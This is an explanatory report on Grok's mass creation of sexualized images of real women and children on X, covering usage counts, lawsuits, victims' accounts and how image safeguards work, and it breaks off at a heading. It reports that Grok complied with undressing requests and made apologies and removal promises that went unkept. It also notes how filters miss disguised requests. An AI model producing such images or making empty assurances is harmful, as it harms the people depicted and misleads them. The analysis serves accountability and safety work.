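# Grok's sexualized images of real people: the global backlash and the legal cases against X and Elon Musk

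## What is Grok, and what happened in the winter of 2025–26?

Grok is an AI chatbot and image generator that Elon Musk's company xAI released in November 2023. It has its own website and app, and it is also part of X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared in bikinis, underwear or transparent clothing. Most of the people in the pictures were women, and some were children. Grok complied with many of these requests and posted the results publicly, often directly beneath the original photograph. The surge in requests lasted until mid-January 2026, and Grok made millions of sexualized images during that time. Regulators, prosecutors and private plaintiffs in many countries responded, and several of their cases were still open in early December 2026.

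### Who owns Grok and X

X Corp. runs the social network X, and X.AI LLC, or xAI, develops Grok. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the outcome of an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law, the holding companies of both became subsidiaries of the same parent, X.AI Holdings Corp., on March 28, 2025. So during the surge one Musk group owned both the tool that made the images and the network that showed them. The two businesses were still separate legal entities, so the Canadian investigation had two respondents.

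On February 2, 2026, SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the whole group. O'Brien (2026), writing for the Associated Press, described the purchase as a step ahead of an expected stock-market listing, and SpaceX went public in June. The deal did not change the structure of X Corp. and xAI, but xAI has since changed its name twice. It became SpaceXAI on July 6 (Gizmodo, 2026), and on October 4 Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence. President Trump had called for a shift toward the term "Super Intelligence", according to *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026). Virginia's attorney general sued the company under its newest name in November but still called it xAI in his public statement.

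### Three routes to the image tools

A user could reach Grok's image tools in three main ways, and the restrictions of January 2026 did not treat them alike.

The most visible way to get an image from Grok was through a public reply on X. xAI operates a Grok account there that works in many ways like any other user's. When someone tags it under a post and adds a short instruction, it replies in the same thread, and everyone who can read the thread can see the picture.

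In late December 2025, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures on X. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) described how a user could hover over any image, click an icon in the bottom right corner and type the desired change into a box. The person in the photograph was not asked for permission or notified. According to the Canadian finding, the click took the user to Grok's website, which edited the image, and the user could then download the result or post it on X.

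People could also use Grok through its own website or app. Anything Grok makes there, or in a private chat window inside X, stays out of public view unless the user shares a link to it. Restricting only Grok's public replies on X would therefore not affect images made in these private settings. A woman who searched X for altered pictures of herself would also not find any that someone had made on the website and kept private.

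### Nudification, sexualized images and the legal terms

Nudification means using AI to alter a photograph so that a real person appears undressed or nearly so. Researchers used a broader category, "sexualized image," when they counted Grok's output. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, applied the term to any picture of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. This definition, reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), does not depend on whether the person consented.

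Non-consensual intimate imagery means nude or sexual images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Laws differ on how much must be visible before an image counts as "intimate". Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is also a legal category, and in many countries it includes realistic images made with AI.

A count of sexualized images does not measure how many crimes were committed, although most of the public argument about Grok has relied on such counts. On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Under the Center's definition this is a sexualized image, since swimwear is enough, but it is not non-consensual intimate imagery, because he published it himself. Suppose Grok made the same edit to a photograph that a woman had posted of herself in a dress, without her consent. The researchers would count her picture the same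 way as Musk's, but its legal status would depend on where she lives. A statute that requires nudity would not cover it, while one that includes near-nudity may. If the person is a child, the law on CSAM is also relevant, and it too varies in what an image must show.

### From the first image generator to the "spicy" setting

xAI assembled the features behind the seemingly sudden surge over sixteen months, in a sequence set out in the Canadian finding. Grok gained an image generator in August 2024, at first only in the chat window inside X and using another company's model. In December 2024 xAI replaced that model with its own, Aurora, and also offered it on the separate website and app. Grok's public account on X began to make images on request in March 2025 and to edit existing ones about a month later. From then on, X had everything the surge needed, because a user could type a request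 under a stranger's photograph and get an altered picture in reply.

In early May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that people were replying to women's photographs and having Grok undress the women. Newcombe, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, credits the discovery to Kolin Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, and notes that the practice seems to have caught on first in Kenya. Grok refused to make anyone fully nude but returned pictures of the women in lingerie or bikinis, usually in the thread and occasionally through a link to a separate chat. According to Digital Camera World, it started refusing such requests after the 404 Media report. The same problem returned on a larger scale the following winter, and by then xAI can hardly have been unaware of it.

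In July 2025 xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face recognizable in an edited photo. This is useful for most photo editing, but it also makes nudified images more convincing. Grok Imagine could also turn pictures into short videos, with a choice of four presets: Custom, Normal, Fun and Spicy. eWeek's *From Taylor to Scarlett* reported that Spicy could produce highly realistic sexual content even when the user had not explicitly asked for it, citing a test by The Verge with a prompt about the singer Taylor Swift. Musk said that users made more than 34 million images within two days of the launch.

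The setting matched how xAI had marketed Grok from the start, as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. Competitors had stricter rules. OpenAI had repeatedly talked about an "adult mode" for users who verified their age but had not released one, according to a Washington Post article that The Spokesman-Review carried during the surge.

In August 2025, fourteen advocacy organizations asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate, in a letter summarized by one of them, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025). The organizations acknowledged that Grok did not offer the Spicy mode for photographs that users uploaded, but objected that the tool could still generate nude images resembling specific people. That winter, users on X mainly exploited the ordinary editing function in public replies, though later accounts often conflate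 the Spicy setting with the surge. The setting is therefore better evidence of what xAI was willing to sell than of how the surge worked.

### The surge

xAI rolled out the "Edit Image" button on December 23 and 24, 2025. Musk promoted it on Christmas Day with a video in which a user adds two children to a photograph of a couple. The first angry reactions came from artists, some of whom swore to stop uploading their work to X.

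Requests to undress people were already growing. *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* reports that Copyleaks, a company that makes tools for detecting AI-generated content, traced the trend to adult performers who had used Grok to make sexualized pictures of themselves for marketing. Other users then began to request similar pictures of women who did not appear to have consented. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one company's reading of Grok's public feed.

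On December 28, Grok's account posted an apology for generating and sharing a sexualized image of two young girls. X Corp. and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they began investigating that day, and X Corp. said it also started its crisis protocol. Three days later, Musk posted his bikini picture and one of a woman's undressed body superimposed on a SpaceX rocket.

Interest then rose sharply. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted about fourteen times as many images in the nine days from December 31 as in the nine days before. Gizmodo reported that altered pictures came to dominate the media tab of Grok's account, which collects its images, until the tab became unavailable.

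The numbers seem to have jumped because the new editing button and Musk's posts showed a very large audience what Grok would do, and every public reply then showed a few more people. Timing alone cannot separate these causes. Press reports at the time linked the button to the surge, and *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) blamed the new feature for the mass misuse. The Canadian commissioner also thinks the button raised the risk. But it had been live for a week when the numbers jumped, and the commissioner found that the trouble arose mainly in public replies, where users had been able to have Grok edit photographs since the spring.

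According to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026), software that digitally undresses people, known as "nudifiers", had existed for years, but mostly on niche websites and Telegram channels, and it usually took some effort or money to use. Grok was free and built into X, which millions of people used every day. Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the New York Times that earlier tools had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform.

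Grok also differed from older nudifiers by publishing the picture as a reply to the victim's own post, where her friends and followers would see it. Older nudifiers gave the user a file, which the user then had to share to humiliate anyone with it.

Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, told Reuters what it was like to be targeted. Just before midnight on New Year's Eve, she posted a photograph of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw notifications that strangers were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She assumed it would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X. When she protested there, copycats asked for more explicit ones. She said she felt shame "for a body that is not even mine". Someone whose picture is put through a private nudifier may never learn of it, which is a different kind of harm, but she doesn't face this public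 harassment.

### First reactions

Musk first responded publicly on January 2, 2026, by posting laugh-cry emojis under AI edits of famous people, including himself, in bikinis. He posted another in reply to a user who compared the feed on X to a bar packed with bikini-clad women. When Reuters asked xAI about reports of sexualized images of children, xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies", its automated response to journalists at the time. Gizmodo received the same reply.

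While the company stayed silent, many people questioned Grok, and news outlets quoted its answers. One post from its account read, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* rightly objected to such reporting because no language model ever "admits" to anything. A chatbot generates an apology or a defiant refusal to apologize depending on what the user asks for, possibly without anyone at xAI approving it. The December 28 apology is therefore evidence that the problem was publicly visible by that date, but poor evidence of what xAI's managers knew or intended.

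X soon said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This position placed responsibility on users, and the companies have maintained it before regulators ever since.

Critics replied that the outcome was foreseeable. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had signed a letter in August 2025 warning that xAI was one small step away from "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". He told Reuters that this was basically what had happened.

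Governments responded within days. On January 2, French ministers reported X to prosecutors and regulators and called the content "manifestly illegal". India's IT ministry wrote to X's local unit that the platform had failed to prevent Grok's misuse. Malaysia's communications regulator took note of public complaints, and the Brazilian lawmaker Erika Hilton reported Grok and X to the federal prosecutor's office and the data protection authority, according to Fortune (2026). The US FTC declined to comment. On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the network had just had its highest engagement ever. He did not mention the images.

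### The main legal steps to December 2026

- **January 2:** French ministers report Grok's output to prosecutors.
- **January 10–16:** Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines block Grok. All three lift their blocks by February 1.
- **January 12:** Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from illegal content.
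- **January 14–15:** California's attorney general and Canada's privacy commissioner open investigations. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sues xAI in New York over altered pictures of herself.
- **January 26:** The European Commission announces an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create.
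- **February 3:** French investigators search X's Paris offices, and Britain's data protection authority opens its own investigations into X and xAI. Ireland's follows later in the month.
- **March 16 and 25:** Three teenagers from Tennessee sue xAI, and then the city of Baltimore does.
- **April 20:** Musk does not appear for a hearing to which Paris prosecutors had summoned him.
- **June 3:** The British MP Jess Asato sues xAI for misuse of private information.
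- **June 11:** Canada's privacy commissioner finds that X Corp. and xAI broke Canadian privacy law. Both companies disagree.
- **October:** Ofcom (2026) publishes an update on its Grok investigation.
- **November 23:** Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's companies under consumer protection law, as Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports. The company says that it acted promptly against misuse.
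- **Early December:** An EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect. The Commission's Grok investigation is by now a "critical stress test" for the Digital Services Act, in the words of Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

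## How many images did Grok make, and of whom?

By the two largest counts, Grok posted 1.8 million or 3 million sexualized images on X at the height of the surge. The lower figure covers only images of women, while the higher one covers images of anyone. Both are estimates by outsiders, who sampled Grok's public posts and used other AI models to sort the images. Marsh, who heads technical research at the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the group's research into AI-made sexual images.

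### The first samples

On January 2, Reuters reviewed the public requests that users sent to Grok during ten minutes around midday on the US East Coast. It counted 102 attempts to have Grok put people in bikinis. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more, sometimes by stripping a woman to her underwear but going no further. Together, these were a little over a quarter of the attempts. Grok may have complied with some of the other 74 too, since most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes and Reuters could not always establish what Grok had done. Ten minutes is too short a period for estimating the total number of images. But because Reuters started from requests, its tally gives a rough idea of how often Grok complied, which the larger counts of finished pictures cannot.

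AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit that investigates algorithms, took a much bigger sample from the week before. Its report, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images Grok made between December 25 and January 1, collected without filtering by content. AI Forensics used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model to classify each image by whether it showed a person, how old the person looked, whether the person was in "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini, and whether the person was a recognizable public figure. Fifty-three percent of the images showed someone in minimal attire, and 81 percent of those people presented as women. A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions.

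Gemini also put the apparent age at 18 or younger in 2 percent of the 20,000 images, or about 400. That figure includes people in any clothing, as a footnote in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) later pointed out. It also includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, so it is not the share of sexualized children. Bouchaud went through these images by hand and found 30, or 0.15 percent of the sample, that showed young women or girls in minimal attire.

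At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts asked Grok for an image, and most of the others asked it questions or wanted something else. About 95 percent of all the posts were replies, nearly always under another person's post. Among users who asked for images, software classified about 83 percent of the faces in profile pictures as male, and first names in usernames gave almost the same figure. Fewer than a third of these users showed a face or gave a first name, though, so the true proportion of men could be somewhat different.

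### Counts from the height of the surge

Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, analyzed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours from January 5 to 6. She identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or "nudifying". Bloomberg reported her results in *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), which The Star republished. The article did not explain how she classified the images.

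According to the same article, the other five leading websites for such images "averaged 79" new ones an hour. This most naturally means 79 for each site, or about 395 for all five, which would mean Grok made about 85 times as many as a typical competitor and 17 times as many as the five together. The figure could also be the combined average for the five sites, but Bloomberg does not say so. Even so, heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* says Grok made almost 100 times as many as the five others "combined". Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* also mistakenly gives the hourly figure of 6,700 as the total for 24 hours, which would be about 160,000.

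Grok was far ahead on any of these readings. Conger and colleagues also compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. At Oh's rate, Grok made more than 43,000 images in under seven hours, although a still image takes less work to make than a video.

For their own estimate, Conger and colleagues obtained a total of 4.4 million images posted by Grok from December 31 to January 8 from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. They then ran 525,000 images from January 1 to 7 through two AI models, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. At least 41 percent of these images most likely contained sexualized imagery of women. Applied to the nine-day total, that share comes to 1.8 million images.

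The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted in the eleven days from December 29. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), the Center used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to assess whether each image was photorealistic, whether it was sexualized and how old the people in it looked, then checked by hand the images that appeared to show children. It found 12,995 sexualized images, or 65 percent of the sample, of which 101 likely showed children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's table, which scales these counts up to estimates of 3,002,712 sexualized images, including 23,338 that likely showed children.

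Musk sued the Center in 2023 for collecting data on hate speech on X, and lost in the first court. However, the Center's total of 4.6 million images in eleven days fits well with Tweet Binder's 4.4 million in nine, because Grok posted far fewer images before December 31.

### From 101 images to 23,000

The estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children is probably the most repeated number in the whole affair, and it rests on 101 pictures. The calculation is short. The share of apparent children in the sample is

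101 ÷ 20,000 = 0.00505, or about half a percent.

The Center's published estimates imply an unrounded total of about 4,621,000 images, so

0.00505 × 4,621,000 ≈ 23,300,

which matches the Center's figure apart from rounding. Each of the 101 pictures therefore stands for about 231 on X.

Another random sample of 20,000 would have contained a few more such pictures or a few less. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a share *p* in a sample of size *n* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). Here that is

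1.96 × √(0.00505 × 0.99495 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.00098,

and multiplying by 4,621,000 gives about 4,500 images. The range is thus roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The same formula gives the overall estimate of 3 million a margin of only about 31,000, or 1 percent, because it rests on 12,995 pictures and not on 101.

These margins cover only sampling error and assume that every image in the sample is labeled correctly. GPT-4.1-mini had an F1 score of 95 percent, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that belong in the category with the share of images in the category that the model flags. If it wrongly included about as many images as it missed, the mistakes would roughly cancel out. If all the mistakes ran in one direction, the true number of sexualized images would be about 2.7 million or 3.3 million. Classifier errors could therefore shift the estimate ten times as much as sampling error,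 but they would not change its order of magnitude.

The errors are less balanced for children. Manually checking the images that the model classed as showing children removes adults included by mistake, but it misses any children the model took for adults. According to Red Hot Cyber, the reviewers confirmed that the subjects were clearly minors, which suggests that they would have excluded a sixteen-year-old who could pass for twenty. This is a reason to think the estimate is somewhat low for teenagers, though nobody has measured by how much.

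### Age, consent and the law

No count established anyone's true age. Reviewers had to judge age from faces and bodies that Grok had generated or altered, usually without knowing who the person was. Reuters could not immediately identify most of the women in its much smaller review. The women in Bouchaud's sample had a median apparent age of 22.5, so many looked young enough that an error of a few years could misclassify a child as an adult or an adult as a child. Images made from a text prompt alone show no real person whose age could be checked.

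The two samples' rates for children also differ by more than chance can explain. Bouchaud's 0.15 percent is less than a third of the Center's. The Center used a wider category than minimal attire, a different model and mostly later dates, and Bouchaud did not claim that his sample was fully representative. I would put more weight on the Center's figure for the surge as a whole, because it comes from a random sample covering most of the period.

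The Center's total does not show how many images were made without consent. The Center did not look at the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes, so its total mixes edited photographs of real people with pictures that Grok invented from text. It also includes pictures that people requested of themselves. Many retellings leave this out. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor that does not represent the organization's official views, calls all 3 million non-consensual. Ten months later, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, also wrote of "millions of nonconsensual sexualized images". There may well have been millions, given how many requests appeared under strangers' photographs, but no count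 has shown it. Copyleaks tried to count only non-consensual images, and its conservative estimate for December 31 was about one a minute in the part of Grok's feed it observed. The Center's average for all sexualized images was 190 a minute.

The Center counted pictures of children in swimwear as sexualized, so its 23,000 sexualized images of children can't be treated as 23,000 items of CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse imagery and has it taken down, assesses every image against the criminal threshold, according to its *Our Methodology and Data Standards*. By that stricter method, it confirmed 4,586 AI-generated images of realistic child sexual abuse, from all tools, in all of 2025. Because the two counts use different criteria, they don't show that Grok made five times as much CSAM in eleven days as the IWF found in a year.

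The Center's figure of 23,000 could also be too low, because it leaves out cartoon-style pictures of children, which the Center estimated separately at about 9,900. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that British law also prohibits non-photographic images of child sexual abuse, so some of these pictures could be illegal too. Musk said he knew of no "naked underage images" made by Grok, but the Center did not count nude images separately.

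### Why the totals disagree

The measurements differ in their dates and in what they counted, and the shares they found range from 41 to 85 percent.

| Measurement | Dates | What counted | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 – January 1 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 – January 8 | Sexualized images of anyone | 65% |
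| Conger and colleagues | January 1–7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| Oh, in The Star | Not stated for the share | Sexualized images | 85% |

Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the gap between 3 million and 1.8 million. Applying the Center's 65 percent to the New York Times total of 4.4 million gives 2.9 million, so the two extra days explain little. If 81 percent of those images showed women, as in Bouchaud's sample, leaving out men removes roughly half a million images and leaves about 2.3 million. The remaining half million probably comes from differences in what each group counted as sexualized. The Center counted every ordinary bikini picture, whereas the Times used a model to detect sexual content and described its own estimate as conservative.

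Oh's results are harder to reconcile with the others. She found the highest share of sexualized images but the lowest hourly number, 6,700, compared with an average of about 11,400 for the Center and 8,300 for the Times, which counted only women. If her 85 percent applies to the same 24 hours, Grok posted about 7,900 images an hour in her data, against an average of more than 20,000 in Tweet Binder's. She may have captured only part of the feed, in which case her hourly figure is too low. That is more likely than January 5 and 6 having been quiet days, since X was boasting of record engagement at the time.

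Every count leaves out pictures that were deleted before researchers collected them. This could happen quickly, since Reuters saw requests disappear within 90 minutes. The totals are also not numbers of victims, because users often asked for several versions of the same photograph. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from the requests of 8,500 users. The number of different people Grok undressed is unknown.

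### Images outside the public feed

All these estimates cover only what Grok posted publicly on X, a limit that MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) mentions for the Center's study. They leave out the material on Grok's own website and app, which was more extreme.

WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* drew on a cache of about 1,200 links to Grok Imagine creations, archived since August 2025. Bouchaud reviewed the roughly 800 that contained images or videos. The material included full nudity, sexual acts and sexual violence, and some of it showed real celebrities or what appeared to be television news presenters. AI Forensics judged that almost a tenth of it showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity. The organization later analyzed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found nudity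 or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority. It reported the suspected images of minors to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French service that handles reports of child sexual abuse material.

These proportions can't be applied to everything Grok Imagine produced. The links survived because users had shared them, and WIRED found some on a forum for deepfake pornography, where the most explicit material is likely to appear. The links show that people used Grok to make such content, but not how much they made, and there is no public estimate of the total.

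### Who was in the pictures

Most of the people were probably not famous. Gemini recognized a public figure in only 6 percent of Bouchaud's images. That share covers pictures of every kind, and the people Gemini recognized most often were Donald Trump, Musk and four footballers, so it overstates how often celebrities appeared in the sexualized ones. But Gemini would not recognize every minor influencer or local politician.

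Nudification elsewhere had already been shifting toward people who are not celebrities. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users request sexual fakes and others make them. It found that people who are not celebrities were 56 percent of the targets overall and 60 percent of those in videos. The study cites the estimate of 3 million images for Grok but does not count Grok's output. It argues that earlier research overlooked private victims because they are scattered, their pictures do not travel far and the public pays them little attention. Grok's pictures appeared under the victims' own posts, which made private victims much easier to see.

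The famous women in the Center's sample included Taylor Swift, Selena Gomez, Kamala Harris and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. Such pictures can also make public life less bearable for women who hold office. Men were targets too, though less often, and Reuters noted a few cases.

Some teenagers posted photographs of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless, such as a picture of them as a ballerina. Other users then replied with sexual or degrading requests. Bouchaud documented several such requests under one girl's post, and Grok complied with all of them. On January 15, 29 percent of the children's images in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, Engadget reported, and even after X removed a post, the picture remained available at its direct address. Teenagers whose photographs were not on X were still at risk, because users can upload pictures from anywhere.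 One of the Tennessee teenagers now suing xAI says her abuser used yearbook and homecoming photographs.

Other users asked for images of injured women. Woman & Home's *Are you at risk of being ‘digitally stripped’?* describes a picture of a woman with cigarette burns on her body and requests for bruises, blood and a forced smile. Counts of sexualized images measure this abuse poorly because they may leave out a picture of a bruised woman in ordinary clothes. They may also leave out one in which Grok removed a Muslim woman's hijab, an example AI Forensics gives of harm beyond sexually explicit content. *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, found that more than half of the requests it collected used similar or repeated wording that served only to undress or degrade someone.

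### What the victims describe

Maddie, a 23-year-old pre-med student, woke up on New Year's Day to find that two strangers had used Grok to alter a photograph of her with her boyfriend at a bar. One removed the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and the other replaced the bikini with dental floss. She told Bloomberg that she felt "hopeless, helpless and just disgusted". She and her friends reported the images to X and got no response. When she reported another post by one of the two users, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules. The pictures were still online when Bloomberg published its article a week later.

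Dawn's *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’* (2026) reports that Samantha Smith, who wrote about her experience on X, told the BBC she felt "dehumanised and reduced into a sexual stereotype". Like the musician Julie Yukari, several women found that protesting made things worse. An influencer known as BBJess said that websites had finally begun to take down older undressed images of her when Grok led to many new ones, and that even more appeared after she defended herself on X. Other women argued with Grok under the pictures. Its replies often included an apology and a promise to remove the images, but many stayed up.

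People also argued that women who already publish revealing pictures had invited the edits. Mikomi, a costume performer who posts erotica, told Bloomberg that some users treated her work as permission to sexualize her in ways she had never agreed to. They had Grok contort her body or put her in fetish outfits, and one user who knew she had survived cancer asked for a picture of her bald. She posted a notice that she did not consent to any edits and blocked Grok's account, but neither helped. She could not simply leave X because she depends on it for her work.

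## Why did Grok's safeguards not stop it?

xAI did build safeguards into Grok, but it seems to have aimed most of them at full nudity and pornography, and most of the pictures Grok posted on X stopped just short of that. Images of children are a different matter, because xAI's own rules prohibited sexualizing them and its checks still let some through. What outsiders know about these safeguards comes from Grok's behavior, xAI's submissions to regulators and the accounts of former employees.

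### How an AI model edits a photograph

Many image generators are diffusion models, a technology that *From Celebrities to Anyone* credits with dramatically expanding nudification. To train one, a developer mixes random noise into captioned pictures and has the model estimate what noise went in. The mixing follows a simple formula:

noisy picture = √*a* × picture + √(1 − *a*) × noise

The picture is almost intact when *a* is close to 1 and almost all static when *a* is close to 0. A model that can estimate the noise at every level can make a new picture by starting from pure static and removing a little of the estimated noise at a time.

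Editing adds the user's photograph to this process:

1. An encoder converts the photograph into numbers that capture the face, pose, lighting and background.
2. A second encoder converts the written instruction into numbers. In a chatbot, a language model often rewrites the instruction first.
3. The model removes noise step by step, and at each step both the photograph and the instruction steer its estimate.
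4. A decoder converts the result back into an ordinary image.

The face stays recognizable because the photograph guides every step, while the instruction changes the clothes. The model cannot reveal the person's actual body, so it generates one that looks plausible given its training pictures and attaches it to the real face. One photograph is enough. Without an editing function, a user would first have to train a model to reproduce the person's appearance, which takes as few as 20 photographs according to the same study.

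Changing a dress into a bikini is the same kind of task for the model as changing it into a winter coat, and nothing in the calculation represents consent. The same is true of generators that do not use diffusion. xAI said that Aurora, which generated Grok's images until July 2025, predicted a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot predicts words.

### Safeguards before anyone makes a request

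A developer can start by removing nude pictures from the training data, which makes the model bad at drawing nudity. The law requires it to remove CSAM anyway. But few developers would remove beach photographs and swimwear catalogs, so filtering the data does little against bikini edits. A model can also combine things it learned separately.

xAI moved in the opposite direction, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from February 2026. The company had originally advised several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing data, so as not to teach the chatbot to produce it. By the summer of 2025 that had changed, and someone who worked on the image generator was told that labeling AI-made nudes was fine. Some workers told Business Insider that they had come across AI-generated CSAM on the job. One lawsuit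 goes further and alleges that xAI trained Grok on CSAM.

The developer can then train the model to refuse. Human reviewers or other AI models reward it for declining forbidden requests, and it learns to decline similar requests even when they are worded in ways nobody listed. Users can still get around this by disguising what they want. In many products, the chatbot that refuses requests is also separate from the model that generates images, so if the chatbot accepts a disguised request, the image model may not refuse it.

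A system prompt, the set of written instructions that the chatbot receives before every conversation, takes less work. The developer can change it in minutes, but the model may misinterpret the instructions or fail to follow them.

### Checks on the request and the photograph

Classifiers, which are programs that sort text or images into categories, can screen requests. The simplest ones look for particular words, so they stop many plainly worded requests but miss slang, euphemisms and languages that the developer did not account for. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it filtered both requests and outputs, for example with classifiers that looked for key words such as "child".

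The Verge's test with Taylor Swift's name suggests that Grok filtered requests more strictly than finished pictures. Grok Imagine made nude pictures of her without being asked, according to *Grok generating AI nudes of Taylor Swift without being prompted, report finds* (Hawkinson, 2025). But when the reporter asked directly for "nude pictures", it returned a blank square, even on the Spicy setting (Deccan Herald, 2025). A working check on finished pictures would have blocked the unrequested nudes too.

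Software can also check the uploaded photograph for a face, recognize many celebrities and estimate a person's age, though it can mistake older-looking teenagers for adults. It cannot determine whether the person agreed to the edit, so a company that wants to prevent nudification has to refuse every edit that undresses a real person, even when users ask for edits of themselves. The company would lose some legitimate users, such as the adult performers who were among the first to use Grok this way.

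xAI had some protection at this point. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) observed that Grok Imagine generally allowed pictures of real people but seemed to put a few extra restrictions on them. The Consumer Federation of America had led a coalition that complained about the tool that August. When it wrote again in January, in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), it recalled that the original app had included some "friction" for using real photographs. There was much less friction on X, where the photograph was already in the thread.

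### Checks on the finished picture

Checking the generated image is probably the most useful safeguard against nudification, because it works however the user phrased the request. A classifier can detect nudity or a person who appears to be a child. It can also compare the new picture with the original and block it if the person is wearing less. Such a check will sometimes block a harmless picture or miss a borderline one, and it adds to the cost of every image.

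Checking the outputs also catches requests that go wrong by accident. Alex Georges, an AI safety researcher, told Ars Technica that an innocent request can produce a sexualized image if the training data link ordinary phrases with younger-looking people or revealing clothes. Belanger reports in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* that Georges advised blocking obviously malicious requests, flagging suspicious ones, and then checking the outputs even when the request looked harmless. Georges runs a company that sells such systems, but simple arithmetic supports his advice. Suppose users send 100,000 forbidden requests and a filter misses one in ten, so 10,000 pictures get through. If a second check on the outputs also misses one in ten, and its mistakes are independent of the first filter's, only 1,000 get through. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent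 if one model does both jobs, which is why Georges advised against letting the generator check its own outputs.

Platforms also use hash matching, mainly to find known CSAM. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of an image. Organizations such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children keep lists of hashes from confirmed abuse images, and a platform can compare every upload with those lists. This works well on old images that people share again, but not on newly generated ones, because their hashes are not on any list. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it used these lists, but according to Siddiqui and colleagues, AI edits did not automatically set off the warnings on X.

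### Limits on access and publication

A company can also restrict who may use the tool and where its pictures appear. These limits reduce the number of people who can misuse the tool, make users easier to trace and keep abusive pictures from reaching an audience, but they do not make the model safer.

xAI relied on one such limit in its privacy impact assessment, an internal document in which a company describes the risks of a product and how it will reduce them. The assessment foresaw that someone could use Grok to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. As a precaution, xAI limited how many requests people could send without logging in, so that anyone who misused Grok more heavily would have an account it could ban. However, everyone who tagged Grok under a post on X was already logged in, and many did it under their own names or faces. The limit was irrelevant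 to the surge.

The assessment did not cover Grok's public account separately, so xAI had in effect assessed how Grok generated images but not how it published them. xAI explained that the account was merely "an alternative means of access" to functions it already offered. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed, because everyone who can read a public thread can see the pictures posted in it. The commissioner's argument is more convincing, even if the software is the same.

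### What xAI's rules allowed

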